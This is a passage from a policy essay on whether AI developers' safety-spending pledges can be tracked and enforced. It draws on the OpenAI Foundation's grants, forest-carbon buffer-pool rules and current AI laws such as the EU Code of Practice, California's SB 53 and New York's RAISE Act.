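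It is also unclear whether the target counts grants approved or money paid out. By early December, the foundation had approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), so it had met the target only if approvals count. At $1 billion a year, the earlier $25 billion promise would take 25 years to fulfil.

Safety research is a small part of the OpenAI Foundation's stated purpose. The foundation lists AI Resilience as one of three programmes, alongside life sciences and civil society. Observer reports that the resilience programme includes improving model safety, protecting young users and preparing for biological threats. None of the accounts gives an amount for model safety alone, so the foundation could spend the whole resilience budget on pandemic preparedness and still keep its promise.

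Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, joined the foundation's board in September 2026, which may make safety grants more likely. But its chair, Bret Taylor, also chairs OpenAI's board, so the foundation isn't fully independent of the company.

The foundation may already have paid for something that the company promised. In 2024, it gave $1 million to an AI safety fund at the Meridian Institute. Meridian was the first administrator of the AI Safety Fund that OpenAI and three other developers announced in 2023, so the grant was probably at least part of OpenAI's contribution. This is not improper, but anyone who added the company's pledge to the foundation's grants would count the same money twice. Observer also reports that Meridian has since disbanded, so money that leaves a company also needs a recipient that will last.

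The same problem arose on a larger scale in 2019. OpenAI set up its for-profit business that year, and the nonprofit's expenses fell to $3.3 million from $51 million in 2018, WTOP News reports. Someone tracking only the nonprofit would have recorded a 94% cut, even though OpenAI's research continued inside the new business. A checker today would also need figures from both the foundation and the company.

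### Forest carbon and the price of a reversal

Forest-carbon programmes have the most developed rules for what happens after a project's payments stop. A landowner earns credits by storing more carbon in trees than a baseline predicts, then sells the credits to companies that want to offset their emissions. If the trees later burn or the owner fells them, the carbon returns to the air, but the buyer has already used the credit.

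California's programme requires landowners to monitor their forests for 100 years after they receive their last credit. Each project also puts some of its credits into a shared *buffer pool*. When an accident such as a fire releases carbon, the programme cancels credits for the same amount of carbon from the pool. But an owner who deliberately cuts down the trees has to replace the lost credits, and some owners who leave the programme early have to replace more than they earned.

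Badgley, Chay and colleagues (2022), in *California's forest carbon offsets buffer pool is severely undercapitalized*, thought the pool was unlikely to last the full 100 years. They estimated that in less than ten years, wildfires had used up at least 95% of the credits meant to cover a century of fires. Those losses were a little under a fifth of the whole pool, and credits set aside for other risks can also cover fires, so the pool was far from empty. They also estimated that a single disease, sudden oak death, could use up all the credits set aside for disease and insects.

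A shared pool would work even worse for AI developers because there are few of them. Suppose each participant has an independent 10% chance of losing everything it contributed, and the pool can cover losses of up to 16% of the total. Losses would exceed that limit about 2% of the time with 100 equal projects, but 34% of the time with four equal developers, because a single failure would lose 25% of the total. The risks also wouldn't be independent, since a price war could push all four developers to cut safety spending at once.

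Safety spending also rarely falls by accident. Managers have usually chosen the cut or allowed it. By the logic of California's rules, the company should then pay, for example by losing a deposit. If the ledger company had deposited 15% of its covered spending in year 3, an independent trustee would hold $45 million. But letting additional safety spending fall from 2% of R&D to 0.5% saved the company $75 million in year 5 alone. A deposit that small wouldn't deter managers who only wanted to save money, though the trustee could use it to fund outside research.

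Making a company repay everything, as a landowner must, would be harder to justify. Carbon that escapes in year 5 cancels the climate benefit of having stored it in year 3, but a cut to red teaming in year 5 doesn't undo the tests run in year 3 or erase what the team learned. The company should explain the cut and perhaps forfeit its deposit, but it shouldn't have to repay money for work it has already done.

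One rule from the carbon market would work well for spending pledges. Verra, a large registry of voluntary carbon credits, has put some of a project's buffer credits on hold after five years without a verified report, and cancelled credits after a longer gap. A pledge could likewise treat a missing report as a reversal until the company shows otherwise. This would have been useful for the corporate emissions targets that disappeared, because companies gained by saying nothing.

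### What the laws require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a rule about resources. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires developers' management bodies to monitor whether the people responsible for managing severe risks have appropriate resources, including staff, money and compute. It sets no minimum and doesn't require developers to publish an amount. But the EU's AI Office can demand information to check compliance, so it could presumably ask for the figures behind a developer's claim that resources were appropriate.

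California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar in its final form. Neither law requires developers to report how much they spend on safety.

The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker. According to The National, it encourages companies to monitor models during training and to set up an internal team that makes sure the controls work. It also encourages them to appoint an external auditor and an independent committee that receives the team's reports. The committee might learn that the team had lost half its staff, but the accord is only "morally binding", so nobody could make the company restore the positions.

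| Rule | Safety-spending figure | Report of a policy change | Protection for staff who disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | None, but resources must be appropriate | To the AI Office, with an explanation of what changed and why | Yes, for telling authorities about severe risks |
| California, SB 53 | None | Published within 30 days, with reasons | Yes, for safety staff who report certain dangers or breaches of the law |
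| New York, RAISE Act | None | Published, much as in California | Mainly through general state employment law |
| White House accord | None | None | None |

Illinois's SB 315 will add an audit requirement from 2028. The requirement alone doesn't produce a spending figure, but auditors could check a spending pledge if it were among the rules they test the developer against.

California law already allows something similar. Suppose the ledger company wrote its 10% pledge into its published framework. If it then spent only 7%, it would violate the framework and therefore the law. A safety researcher who reported the shortfall to the state attorney general would probably have legal protection, which she would lack if the pledge appeared only in a blog post. If the company dropped the pledge, it would have to publish the new framework and its reasons within 30 days.

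This usefully makes a voluntary promise harder to abandon quietly, but it has limits. The company reports the change after making it, so outsiders get no advance warning. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the $75 million that the ledger company saved in one year. If the pledge expires on schedule, the framework contains nothing for the company to break or amend, and the law requires no further figures.

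### Would longer duties put companies off?

A developer might reasonably prefer to promise nothing rather than promise three years of spending and accept six years of scrutiny, because a sensible cut in year 5 could produce a hostile headline. If enough companies feel this way, strict rules will lead to fewer pledges and perhaps less safety spending. The study of corporate emissions targets gives this worry some support, since targets disappeared more often in countries that required environmental disclosure.

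Governments can require reporting without requiring the spending. A law could oblige every large developer to report the share of its R&D that goes to safety, whether or not it has made a pledge. A company that promised 10% would then face no more reporting than a rival that promised nothing, so the duty wouldn't discourage it from promising. Reporting would also continue after the pledge lapsed. Canada's drug companies report under a rule like this.

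If companies had to report their safety spending, those that spent a small share on safety would be tempted to relabel ordinary work as safety research, and a developer that did excellent work cheaply might look negligent. Regulators could reduce both problems by having auditors check the definitions and by letting companies explain their numbers. A badly designed figure could still encourage companies to spend for show.

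Until such a law exists, the objection has some merit, and a short period of continued reporting is a sensible compromise. A company that agrees to three more years of reporting can still cut its safety budget the day after its pledge ends, as long as it publishes the new figure.
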